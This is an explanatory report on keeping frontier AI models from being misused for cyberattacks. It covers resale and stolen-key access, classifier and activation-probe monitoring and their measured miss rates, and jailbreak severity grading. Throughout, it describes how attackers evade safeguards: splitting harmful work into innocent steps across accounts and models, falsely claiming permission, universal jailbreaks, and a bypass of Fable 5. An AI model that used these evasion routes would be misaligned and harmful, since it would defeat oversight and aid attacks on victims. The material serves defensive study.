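These examples show how badly a country list can fail, though none of them is a cyberattack. Anthropic doesn't sell to China or Russia, and the users had done nothing to get around that rule. They had chosen a Chinese service, probably in some cases because they didn't want an American company to see their work. Anthropic couldn't screen them because they never dealt with it directly, and Moonshot and DeepSeek had no reason to enforce Anthropic's rules on its behalf.

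*Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, reports that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and that DeepSeek did not answer a question Bloomberg sent outside office hours. Just before Anthropic published its report, China's commerce ministry had called distillation accusations by US security agencies groundless and accused the United States of trying to monopolise the AI industry. The ministry's statement did not address the forwarding of customers' requests.

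Anthropic also says it doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers. Anthropic's account is much more specific than the US claims about Moonshot in July, which researchers criticized for lacking evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). But it relies on logs that only Anthropic can see. The two Chinese companies could help settle the matter by explaining which models handled their customers' requests on those dates.

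### Stolen keys

A thief with a company's API key doesn't have to pass any entry check, because the company already has. The provider bills the company for the thief's requests and logs them under the company's name, so the first person to read the logs will suspect an innocent customer. The thief can also sell the key, often through brokers who supply the resale market.

GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause), attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The hacktivist worked for a month using only stolen keys that developers had left exposed in public software packages. Switching between keys mixed the attack traffic with the key owners' ordinary work.

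According to Anthropic, this one hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. The hacktivist then built a dark web site where visitors could search by name for people connected with the targeted movement. A French speaker in Europe could probably have bought an ordinary account, so stolen keys are also a problem in countries where anyone can sign up.

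GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal actor, broke into hotel booking and financial technology companies. It took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it. It then turned to the AI industry, where it tricked one vendor's automated testing system into revealing keys for several providers' models. It used those keys to keep attacking the vendor and to attack unrelated targets.

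A further campaign from the same servers attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, seeking access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to reach the model, and all failed. Anthropic says that its own systems were never breached and that the stolen keys came from customers. The choice of targets still shows a weakness in withholding a model from the public: outside testers and other partners may need early access, and each gives attackers another way to try to get in.

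Keys and logins often leak. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examined one free sample of data that malware had stolen from 5,871 computers in 162 countries. The sample contained 561 Anthropic login tokens, of which 164 had not yet expired, and 24 working API keys for Google's Gemini, OpenAI and two other AI services. An unexpired token doesn't guarantee entry, since the owner or provider may have cancelled the session. Okta also cites an organisation that lost nearly $1 million to AI theft and a software architect who received a $25,000 bill.

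Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* provides some evidence from outside the AI providers. Its researchers left AI servers exposed as bait, and between March and May 2026 they caught three operators using them to run offensive tools, two of which were automated penetration-testing programs. The bait was self-hosted AI software, so the experiment shows that attackers want other people's computing but is weaker evidence of how they get into a closed provider's accounts.

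People looking for discounted access can have their own logins stolen and resold. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, advertised cheap Claude access but gave its customers another model. Its software also stole their Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

### Shell companies and borrowed identities

A barred company can also become a customer by hiding who it is. Anthropic says that MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, set up its own resale service through a shell company that doesn't disclose the connection. The service offers only models from Anthropic and OpenAI, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic takes this as evidence that MiniMax built the service to collect conversations for training. That is plausible, but barred customers mainly want American models, so an independent reseller might offer the same models.

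Anthropic's majority-ownership rule would cover the shell company, but only after someone had discovered its owner. Anthropic's report doesn't name the company, so other providers' customers and outside researchers can't check the link.

The evidence on false identity documents is thinner. Qian writes that AI-made documents and faces have passed remote identity checks on major platforms. She also reports, based on informal conversations and desk research, that agents recruit real people in poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to complete the checks. A documented black market in iris scans makes this second claim more plausible. It sold scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya for under $30 each, for use with Worldcoin, a project that scans eyes to confirm that users are human. None of this shows how often a recruited person gets past Anthropic's own check.

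Criminals can also trick people into completing a real identity check for them, without paying them. GTG-50020 sent people to fake verification pages that passed their details to the real service. The victims verified their identity, and the group took over the session. Anthropic doesn't say that the group did this to an AI provider.

Some fraudsters instead apply through schemes meant for people with little money or a special need. In February, Anthropic named educational accounts, security research programmes and startup schemes as the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. It has tightened the checks on all three, which makes applying harder for honest students and researchers too.

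### What gives a disguised user away

A provider rarely has proof that an account is a front. It has signs, and each of them also fits some honest customers.

| Sign | What it misses | Honest users it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts share payment methods, network addresses or timing | Resellers who give each account its own card and connection | Staff or students who share a company card or campus network |
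| An account's work changes suddenly | A thief who uses each key lightly, or whose victim is a security firm | A company that starts a new project or hires a penetration tester |
| One account does many unrelated tasks | A network that gives each account only a few requests a day | A business that sells a product built on the model |
| Computer settings suggest an unsupported country | Anyone who changes the settings | Emigrants who keep their home settings |

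**Shared traces** are most useful for catching careless operators. In DeepSeek's earlier distillation campaign, accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Anthropic then used technical details attached to the requests to trace them to particular researchers at the company. Moonshot used several types of account in its early campaign, which made it harder for Anthropic to recognise the activity as one operation.

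Alibaba later reached Claude through nearly 5,000 accounts, using disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which send traffic through ordinary household internet connections. Okta warns that blocking such connections is risky because most have little or no history of abuse. Blocking a whole country would be even less precise. Qian notes that Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026 and hints that hidden Chinese users are part of the reason, but a block would also shut out the many programmers and banks there that are entitled to use Claude.

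Shared traces also point to the reseller, but not necessarily to the person behind a request. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba moved to a second, where some accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If an attacker had used the same pool, the payment and network records could have made the attack look like an AI company's work.

**A sudden change in an account's work** is the most useful sign of a stolen key. If requests from a hotel's booking assistant turn to moving through a company's network, something is probably wrong. The sign is much weaker if the key belongs to a software company whose engineers often ask about servers. Thieves can also switch among several stolen keys, so that each owner's traffic changes only a little. A new location can help confirm a theft, but thieves can use a proxy near the victim, and an honest company may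 appear to move when it rents servers abroad.

**Unrelated tasks** can expose a reseller that puts many customers on one account. Anthropic describes an account that appeared to belong to one person but served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages within days. One customer spent about an hour writing a grant application for virus research. The account had a new, random email address and logged in through proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. The email address and proxies matter because many businesses also do varied work. *KeyPooling* (2026) points out that OpenAI's terms forbid customers to sell API keys but let them build products for their own users. A homework app can therefore produce a mix of questions similar to a reseller's.

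**Location settings** caused a public argument in the summer of 2026. Claude Code had been quietly marking some users for Anthropic by altering a line that gave the date. Malwarebytes found that the marker depended on the address the user's software sent requests to and on whether the computer's clock was set to a Chinese time zone. An Anthropic employee called it an experiment against unauthorised resellers and distillation, and said the company was removing it because it now had stronger protections. A critic quoted in The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* objected that skilled attackers could easily get around it. He was probably right, since changing a clock setting takes seconds. Such a marker mostly finds people who aren't trying very hard to hide, and it may also flag people outside China whose clocks are still set to Chinese time, such as a Chinese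 student in London.

Two of the four signs depend on what the user asks for, so checking for them requires some record of the requests. The platform that served virologists sent its traffic through American servers and a service with no data retention, which hid the content. Anthropic discovered the platform while investigating a request that its biology classifier had blocked.

If a provider banned every account flagged by a single sign, most of those banned could be honest customers, even if the sign were fairly accurate. Suppose 1,000 of a provider's million accounts belong to resellers. A sign that catches 90% of resellers and wrongly flags 1% of honest customers would flag 900 resellers and 9,990 honest customers. If the provider also required a second, independent sign with the same accuracy, it would flag 810 resellers and about 100 honest customers. These rates are invented, and real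 signs overlap, since a traveller may have both a strange location and an unusual network. Combining signs would help less than this example suggests, though probably still a lot.

Anthropic can ask a user to verify their identity when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. This is fairer than banning on suspicion, because most honest customers can show a passport. But a reseller can pay someone with a passport to take the check.

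## Detecting attack work in the model's traffic

A user who passed an identity check with a genuine passport can still ask for help breaking into a hospital, and so can a thief using the API key of a vetted company. To catch either of them, the provider has to search millions of requests and answers for the few that belong to an attack. Automated systems do nearly all of this searching, but the provider first has to define what they should look for.

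### Four categories of cyber work

When Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 back on sale in the summer of 2026, it published a detailed list of what the model's classifiers should and shouldn't block. Anthropic sorts cyber work into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; writing or debugging malware; evading antivirus software; sending stolen data to an attacker's machine; sabotaging power or water systems | Block all of it |
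| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; guessing or stealing passwords; moving between machines in a network; writing exploits; finding flaws that other available models can't find | Block it on the public model |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning systems that anyone can reach; finding flaws that other tools already find; testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
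| Benign use | Secure programming; installing fixes; analysing logs; responding to an intrusion; taking malware apart to study it | Allow it |

High-risk dual use is the hardest category. For example, a tester hired by a company and a criminal can both ask, in the same words, for a script that tries 200 common passwords on every account at the company's login page. The difference is whether the company agreed to the test, and the proof is in a contract outside the conversation. Anthropic therefore leaves this decision to its verification programme, not to Fable 5's classifiers.

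The other categories also cover work that both attackers and defenders do. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly do some of the prohibited work, such as checking whether a program can get past antivirus software, but it blocks this work because attackers gain much more from the help. Studying malware counts as benign because defenders do it every day. But GTG-20006, the Russian group that rebuilt its malware whenever a security product reacted to it, also had good reason to study why a program was detected.

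The boundary between high and low risk moves as other models improve. Next year, several models may be able to find a flaw that only Fable can find today, and a request to look for it would then become low-risk. This makes sense, because blocking the request at that point would hinder defenders without denying attackers much. But the boundary is difficult to apply, since the classifier has to judge how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it.

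### What a wider safety margin costs

A classifier typically scores each request, and the provider chooses the score at which to block. Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it calls this extra zone a safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to pass, and the company made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

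Most of the burden falls on people doing low-risk work, such as administrators scanning their company's own public servers. In June, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block a bypass that Amazon researchers had found. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the size of the increase, so outsiders can't tell whether the extra protection justifies the additional false flags.

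Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Fable 5 blocks, so a blocked user usually gets a weaker answer rather than none. That may be fine for a simple bug, but it is worse for a security team with an intruder in its network, which may have chosen Fable because the problem was hard. If such teams come to expect blocks, some will switch to a downloaded open-weight model, while determined attackers keep trying to get past the provider's classifier.

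### Classifiers, probes and staged review

The most direct way to monitor a model is to have a second AI model read the conversation as text. This kind of text classifier can take wording and context into account, but running it on every message takes a lot of computing power. It takes even more when the main model works as an agent, because the classifier has to read each command along with much of what came before. The classifier also adds a delay if the user has to wait for its result.

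A probe needs much less computing because it reuses calculations the main model has already made. As a model processes each token, it produces thousands of intermediate numbers called activations, which carry information about the text so far. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. Researchers train it by searching for weights that give harmful examples high scores and harmless examples low ones. In early tests by Anthropic, simple probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size, while adding almost no computing.

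Providers can combine the two. A screen that needs little computing checks all traffic, and a classifier that needs more then decides whether to block the exchanges the screen flagged as suspicious. The screen can be oversensitive because its mistakes use some computing but don't block anyone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that a two-stage system was about as hard to trick as a single classifier that read every exchange, and needed less than a fifth of the extra computing. Adding probes improved performance further. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use systems that start with a probe, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026).

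Long conversations are a particular problem for probes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks and found that existing designs performed poorly when the input was much longer. An attacker's session can be long, with a few harmful commands among pages of code and error messages. New designs handled the length, but the probes also needed varied training examples to work on long exchanges with the model and against people trying to fool them.

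The last layer of monitoring reviews conversations after the model has answered. A live check has to decide almost at once, usually from one conversation, while a later review can compare many conversations over days or weeks. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a blocked request, hoping one gets through. Each version might look like an ordinary failed request, but together they are obviously an attempt to get past the safeguards.

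### A probe trained on attack sessions

Most providers say little about how well their monitors work. One of the most detailed public tests comes from Reflection AI, developer of the model Beam. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect harmful cyber requests and harmful help from the model.

The researchers needed many examples of attacks, so they had an AI agent play the attacker. The agent received a harmful goal and tried to get a target model to carry it out. If the target refused, the agent could go back to an earlier point and try something else. They added records of real use and examples from two outside suppliers, for a total of 52,387 training conversations. Half of these were longer than about 18,600 tokens.

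Another AI model divided each conversation into chunks, such as a single request or action. It answered a fixed set of policy questions about each chunk and used the answers to label the chunk harmful or harmless. If the answers conflicted, it left the chunk unlabelled. The training set had more than a million labelled chunks. Because the labels apply to chunks instead of whole conversations, the probe can learn to flag a harmful request and remove the flag if the model refuses.

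The probe has about 350,000 parameters, compared with Beam's 501 billion. For each token, it reads 5,120 activations from one layer of Beam, reduces them to 64 numbers and combines these with a running memory of the conversation. The researchers compared the probe with Kimi K3 and two other models, all of which read the text. They set each monitor's alarm level to flag at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a separate set, then repeated the test with a limit of 1%.

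| | Probe, 5% limit | Kimi K3, 5% limit | Probe, 1% limit | Kimi K3, 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks detected | 93.1% | 72.7% | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Harmful conversations detected | 94.1% | 92.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

At the 5% limit, the probe was much better at locating the harm but only slightly better at telling which conversations contained any. Its advantage was larger at the stricter limit, which is closer to what a large service needs. The comparison is a little unfair to Kimi K3, a general model with no special training for the job. The labels also came from an AI model, so a detection rate of 93.1% means agreement with those labels, which could be wrong.

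False alarms varied a lot with the kind of traffic. At the 5% limit, the probe flagged 2.5% of harmless conversations in the artificial data and 6.9% in the records of real use. The rate was about 19% for conversations from Gray Swan, a supplier of simulated attacks, although that sample was small. In a separate set of 3,217 harmless programming sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% at the same limit and 0.09% at the stricter one. A provider whose customers mostly write ordinary software would therefore see far fewer false alarms than one that serves security firms.

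Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks from an automated attacker that had already beaten Beam's own safeguards. The attacks succeeded in 8.27% of attempts, and in 0.56% they also escaped the probe. But for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested, at least one successful attack escaped. The attacker got no feedback from the probe. A real attacker can reword a request after every block, so the rate in live use would probably be higher than 0.56%.

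In the main test, 795 of 2,828 harmful conversations got their first alarm only after the first harmful chunk had passed, and 168 got none. A late alarm is still useful for finding the user, but the agent may already have done damage, such as wiping a database.

The probe took little computing power to run. With 64 people using Beam at once, the probe cut the model's output by 0.6% when it had its own graphics chip and by 4.8% when it shared one with Beam. When they shared a chip, the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

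A probe works only with the model it was trained on, and only the model's operator can read its activations. A foreign government or an outside security company therefore can't attach its own probe to a closed model. It has to trust the provider's monitoring or ask for the text of the traffic.

### Harmful jobs made of harmless steps

In September 2025, the espionage group GTG-1002 split its attack into small jobs that looked routine. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests how well text monitors recognise this tactic. Its collection of about 6,200 conversations includes 582 in which a user splits a harmful goal into three to thirteen innocent-looking requests, along with 583 harmless counterparts. The harmful goals cover several kinds of misuse, including hacking.

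In one example, an agent drafts an email asking people for their passwords, sends it, collects the replies and logs in with the stolen passwords. Dozens of messages later, it emails the stolen data to the attacker. The researchers wanted a monitor to raise its first alarm after the agent's first harmful step but before it achieved its goal. They tested 17 monitor set-ups and allowed each to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations. The table shows results for four of them, all using Google's Gemma 4 model as the monitor.

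| What the monitor reads and judges | Harmful conversations flagged | First alarm in the right period |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's current message only | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation so far, judging the intent behind the tasks | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation so far, judging the assistant's current action | 94% | 43% |
| Quotes selected from the conversation so far | 93% | 50% |

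Monitors miss fewer harmful conversations when they have access to earlier messages. A monitor given only the current message missed more than 20% of harmful conversations, while one given the whole conversation missed less than 5%.

The low timing scores are less worrying than they seem because nearly all the mistimed alarms were early, and many came at steps that prepared for the harm without causing it. The monitor that judged intent scored especially low, partly because it often flagged the user's request just before the assistant acted on it. Early alarms are often useful if the provider uses them to choose accounts for closer review, but if it blocks a conversation at every alarm, they interrupt work that might have been harmless.

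Refusals also caused false alarms. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the assistant's actions flagged 28 to 48% of the conversations in which it refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as mistakes because no harm followed. A provider looking for attackers may still find them useful, since someone who keeps asking for stolen passwords is worth watching even if the model always refuses.

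The benchmark also covers prompt injection, in which an agent follows an instruction hidden in an email or web page it reads. The user is innocent, so the monitor that looked for bad intent in the user's requests had little to detect. It had the best detection rate on split-up requests but did barely better than chance on prompt injection, so a monitor tuned to one kind of attack can be almost useless against another. The monitor that judged the assistant's actions did very well on both.

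These results probably overstate how well the monitors would work in practice. A single AI model wrote all the assistant's messages and the simulated results of its commands, and nobody adapted the attacks to evade the monitors. Each monitor could also read the whole job in one conversation. GTG-1002 split its work among separate instances of Claude, so a monitor that read one instance's conversation would have missed the rest. Allowing 10% false alarms is fine for comparing monitors but far too lenient for a large service.

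### Why most alarms are false

False alarms are an even bigger problem here than in the search for resellers, because attacks are probably much rarer. As an illustration, suppose a provider handles 10 million sessions and 1 in 100,000 is part of an attack, for a total of 100 attack sessions. A first screen catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions. A second, more careful check then keeps 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones.

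| | Attack sessions | Harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged by the first screen | 99 | About 10,000 |
| Still flagged after the second check | About 94 | About 100 |

Only about 1 in 100 alarms is real after the first screen, compared with nearly half after the second check. If an investigator needed half an hour for each alarm, reviewing the first list would take about 5,000 hours and reviewing the second would take less than 100. However, adding the second check means that five more attacks are missed.

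This example assumes a first screen that performs better than the Reflection AI probe. At the stricter limit, the probe flagged 0.09% of harmless programming sessions, close to the 0.1% assumed here, but it caught only 80% of harmful conversations in its main test. At that detection rate, the final list would include about 76 attacks instead of 94. At the looser limit, the probe's 5.4% false-alarm rate in the main test would produce about 540,000 false alarms in the first screen.

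The example also assumes that the second check can clear 99% of the false alarms. That is plausible for a programmer whose code resembled an exploit, but much less so for a hired penetration tester, whose session contains the same commands as an attack. If the second check kept 10% of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 1,000 harmless sessions would remain alongside the 94 attacks.

A serious attacker rarely uses just one session, so the 100 attack sessions might come from only ten attackers. The provider may need to catch only one session from each attacker, provided it can then find that attacker's other sessions.

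### What one conversation can't show

An attacker can make that search difficult by splitting the work across sessions or accounts. In one session, someone asks which software a hotel's booking server runs. In a second, someone asks for an explanation of a flaw in that software, and in a third, for help with a script that fails on a test machine. If all three requests came from one account and the provider kept them, reviewers could later connect them. If they came from three accounts, reviewers would have to rely on the signs of shared control that expose resellers, or on details in the text such as the server's name.

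If an attacker uses several companies' models, no single provider can see the whole attack. The attacker could ask Claude to explain the flaw, ask a GPT model to repair the script, and leave the openly criminal part to a downloaded model, where no provider logs the requests. Each closed model's provider would then see only requests that look reasonable. Dividing the work this way takes some planning, but software that connects several models can do it automatically.

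False claims of permission also limit detection. GTG-1002 told Claude that it was doing defensive testing, and the hacker in Addis Ababa kept getting help by insisting that he had permission. A classifier can't check such claims with the target. Accepting them lets attackers get help by lying, but ignoring them blocks testers who do have permission.

Records from other sessions can sometimes show that a user is lying about testing one client's security. The claim becomes less believable when the user's account is used to attack companies in nine countries, or to search stolen files for something to sell. A careful attacker can avoid this by using a new account for each victim, but that takes more time and money.

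### Keeping customers' conversations

All this later review depends on stored records. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) acknowledged that the company's safety systems for customers with no data retention judged each interaction separately. Anthropic says stolen customer credentials are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

Customers have good reasons to object, since a law firm's prompts may contain a client's secrets and a hospital's may contain medical records. Willing reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of Anthropic's models over the 30-day rule, and that banks and law firms couldn't adopt them because storing the data would have broken privacy rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have logged its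 private questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI.

Stored conversations can also be used for purposes the customer never agreed to. According to the same article, a court in a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. The order did not affect customers whose conversations OpenAI did not store.

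Foreign customers have the added worry that American courts and agencies could obtain logs held by an American company. Forrester wrote in June that "safety monitoring" and "potential government visibility" had become "adjacent concepts". Its evidence was thin, because the White House order it cited had a similar 30-day period but dealt with companies voluntarily sharing models with the government before release, not with customers' prompts. Still, a European ministry that uses Claude to study its own weaknesses might reasonably prefer to have no record of that work in the United States.

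Anthropic tries to limit these risks by restricting access to the stored conversations. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that no employee can read them by default. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in particular cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years instead of the usual 30 days, according to the DeepLearning.AI article.

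These limits mainly protect customers from curious employees. They protect less against a court order, and a thief could still break into the data store.

### Monitoring without reading

Both companies are now trying to keep the benefits of retention while holding less of their customers' data. Anthropic's new scheme lets customers store the logs themselves. In OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, automated software looks for patterns across related requests and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the prompts or answers, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). In the August preview, customers could keep the data on their own systems or have OpenAI store it with encryption keys the customer controlled. Under OpenAI's current instructions, customers who want zero retention with this system must set up storage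 they control.

OpenAI's scheme sends the warning to OpenAI, but Anthropic's sends it to the customer. Warning the customer works well if someone has stolen its key, because the customer knows what its staff were doing and can cancel the key. It fails if the customer is the attacker. Live classifiers still run, and Anthropic limits the scheme to eligible organisations, which should keep out most criminals. But a front company that passed the eligibility check would learn from the warning that somebody had noticed it.

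A narrow signal can also make it harder to detect an attack spread across several customers. Suppose a thief uses keys stolen from five customers to attack one bank. If the provider held all the logs, it could search them for the bank's name and find the whole campaign. If each customer holds its own logs, the provider may get five separate signals with nothing to connect them, or each customer may get a warning only about its own key. Neither company said in its announcement whether its system can link such cases.

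The DeepLearning.AI article makes a different objection, that even if a company promises its employees can't see the data, its software still can, because it has to decrypt the text to scan it. When the article appeared in September, neither company had published an independent audit of its design or the specific criteria for what it treats as unsafe. The complaint about criteria is partly unfair to Anthropic, whose four categories are quite detailed. But they describe individual kinds of work, so a customer can't tell from them what pattern across many sessions would trigger a warning.

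Publishing the patterns used to detect attack work would help attackers avoid them. An independent auditor could check the detection rules without making them public, which would probably reassure foreign customers more than another promise from the provider.

### Models served through other companies' clouds

The provider also has an incomplete view when customers reach a model through another company's cloud. On Google's and Amazon's clouds, the logs that Anthropic requires stay with the cloud company.

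Cloud companies could do more monitoring of their own. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, discusses three methods. A cloud company could check who its customers are, scan the content of a selected group for signs of misuse, or look for unusual patterns in how much computing customers use. The paper suggests combining these. If a classifier flagged a customer's content just as the customer's computing use jumped, the company might be justified in inspecting particular logs, unless the customer was verified and the work fitted its stated purpose.

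Goemans and colleagues acknowledge several obstacles to this scanning. Contracts and privacy laws may forbid it, cloud companies would have to coordinate, and the checks would be expensive. A customer who rents bare hardware to run an open-weight model is even harder to monitor, because the cloud company doesn't handle the prompts. Scanning those prompts might require advances in confidential computing, which processes data while hiding it from the machine's owner.

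Computing use would be easier to measure without reading anyone's text, but it is probably a weak sign of an attack. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed only $168 of use to take over the simulated network in AISI's hardest test. A cloud company with thousands of business customers probably wouldn't notice a bill of that size.

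## Grading and repairing a bypassed safeguard

Some users get past the refusals and classifiers with a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that defeats its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any provider at present. So when someone reports a jailbreak, the provider has to work out how much it would help an attacker, because some repairs are urgent and others would hinder honest users too much to be justified.

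### How far a jailbreak reaches

Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifier would have blocked only as a precaution, such as help finding a flaw that free scanners also find. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour and little else, so an attacker planning a whole intrusion would need another for each blocked step. A universal jailbreak unlocks an entire class of harmful behaviour, so the same method might get help with finding a flaw, exploiting it and moving through the victim's network.

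### How long the safeguards hold

By December 2025, AISI had broken the safeguards of every system it had tested. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time this took rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months. It attributes the increase to developers' work on safeguards, because more capable models were not much harder to break.

According to The Decoder, AISI later took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. AISI then found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, some of them within hours. The jailbroken model seemed to keep its hacking skill, according to a summary of OpenAI's system card by the security company Penligent.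 OpenAI blocked the jailbreaks AISI had found before release, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones. OpenAI had also used over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, so the effort a company puts into testing does not reliably indicate how well its safeguards will hold.

OpenAI's newer models resist jailbreaks better. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This test left out the classifiers that also protect the public version. Four private firms tested the protected model and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and it put mitigations in place. The firms have long worked for OpenAI and used its criteria, so their result is weaker evidence than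 a similar one from AISI would be.

Fable 5 has the best published record of resisting jailbreaks. Before its launch, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's staff together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, and Anthropic says none found a universal jailbreak. SC Media reports that a public bug bounty drew about 100,000 attempts, which produced two jailbreaks for specific tasks and no universal one. In an automated test, the attacking software had 400 turns and could go back whenever the safeguards blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks in the test were simple, and Anthropic had seen no successes on more realistic ones.

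These figures come from Anthropic, and at least one outsider disputes the general picture. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, claimed to have broken Fable 5. At the end of June, Anthropic considered every jailbreak reported by then to be minor.

The same article describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof means a bypass always exists, but it doesn't mean anyone can find one quickly. A jailbreak that takes experts months to find is much less of a threat than one that takes six hours, at least until somebody publishes it.

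### The draft severity scale

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up even expert hackers |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
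| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

Capability gain is about hacking skill, while ease of weaponisation is about skill with AI models. A jailbreak could therefore produce exploits that impress an expert hacker but that only an expert in prompting could reproduce.

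The grader adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five bands: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Each band is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. But if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is.

A grader can raise the calculated band but can't lower it. A grader might raise it, for example, when no repair is possible in the near term, or when a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical, previously unknown flaw in widely used software. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a database attack that appears in common tutorials is CJS-0.

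Anthropic uses a real flaw, Log4Shell, to show how a grade depends on timing. The flaw was in a free logging component used by a huge number of programs, and it became public in December 2021. Suppose someone had jailbroken a model at that time and got it to find the flaw before any other tool could. The capability gain would have been large, because the attacker would have had a way into a huge number of systems with no defense against it. If someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds the same flaw in the same code, the grade is CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell and the model adds no capability.

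This rule means grades go out of date. In June 2026, a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would have given attackers abilities that no other public model offered. By December, they could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, so the jailbreak would now be worth much less to them.

That is a sensible way to decide how urgently to respond, but it is a poor measure of a company's safeguards. A provider whose safeguards fail every week could receive only CJS-0 grades, as long as a competitor sells an equally capable model with weaker protection.

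### What the Amazon researchers found

Amazon researchers found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and their finding led to the June 2026 US order against foreign users. Anthropic showed the research to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives her account.

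The researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. It refused a direct request to look for security problems, but the researchers got it to identify flaws another way. With several manual steps, they then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic describes one result as code that demonstrates how to exploit a flaw. The two descriptions may differ less than they seem to, since one way to test a repair is to try the attack it is meant to stop.

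When Anthropic gave the same problems to other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried on the exploit produced the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic had also said on the day of the order that other public models could find the flaws without any bypass. On this evidence, the capability gain is zero and the finding is CJS-0.

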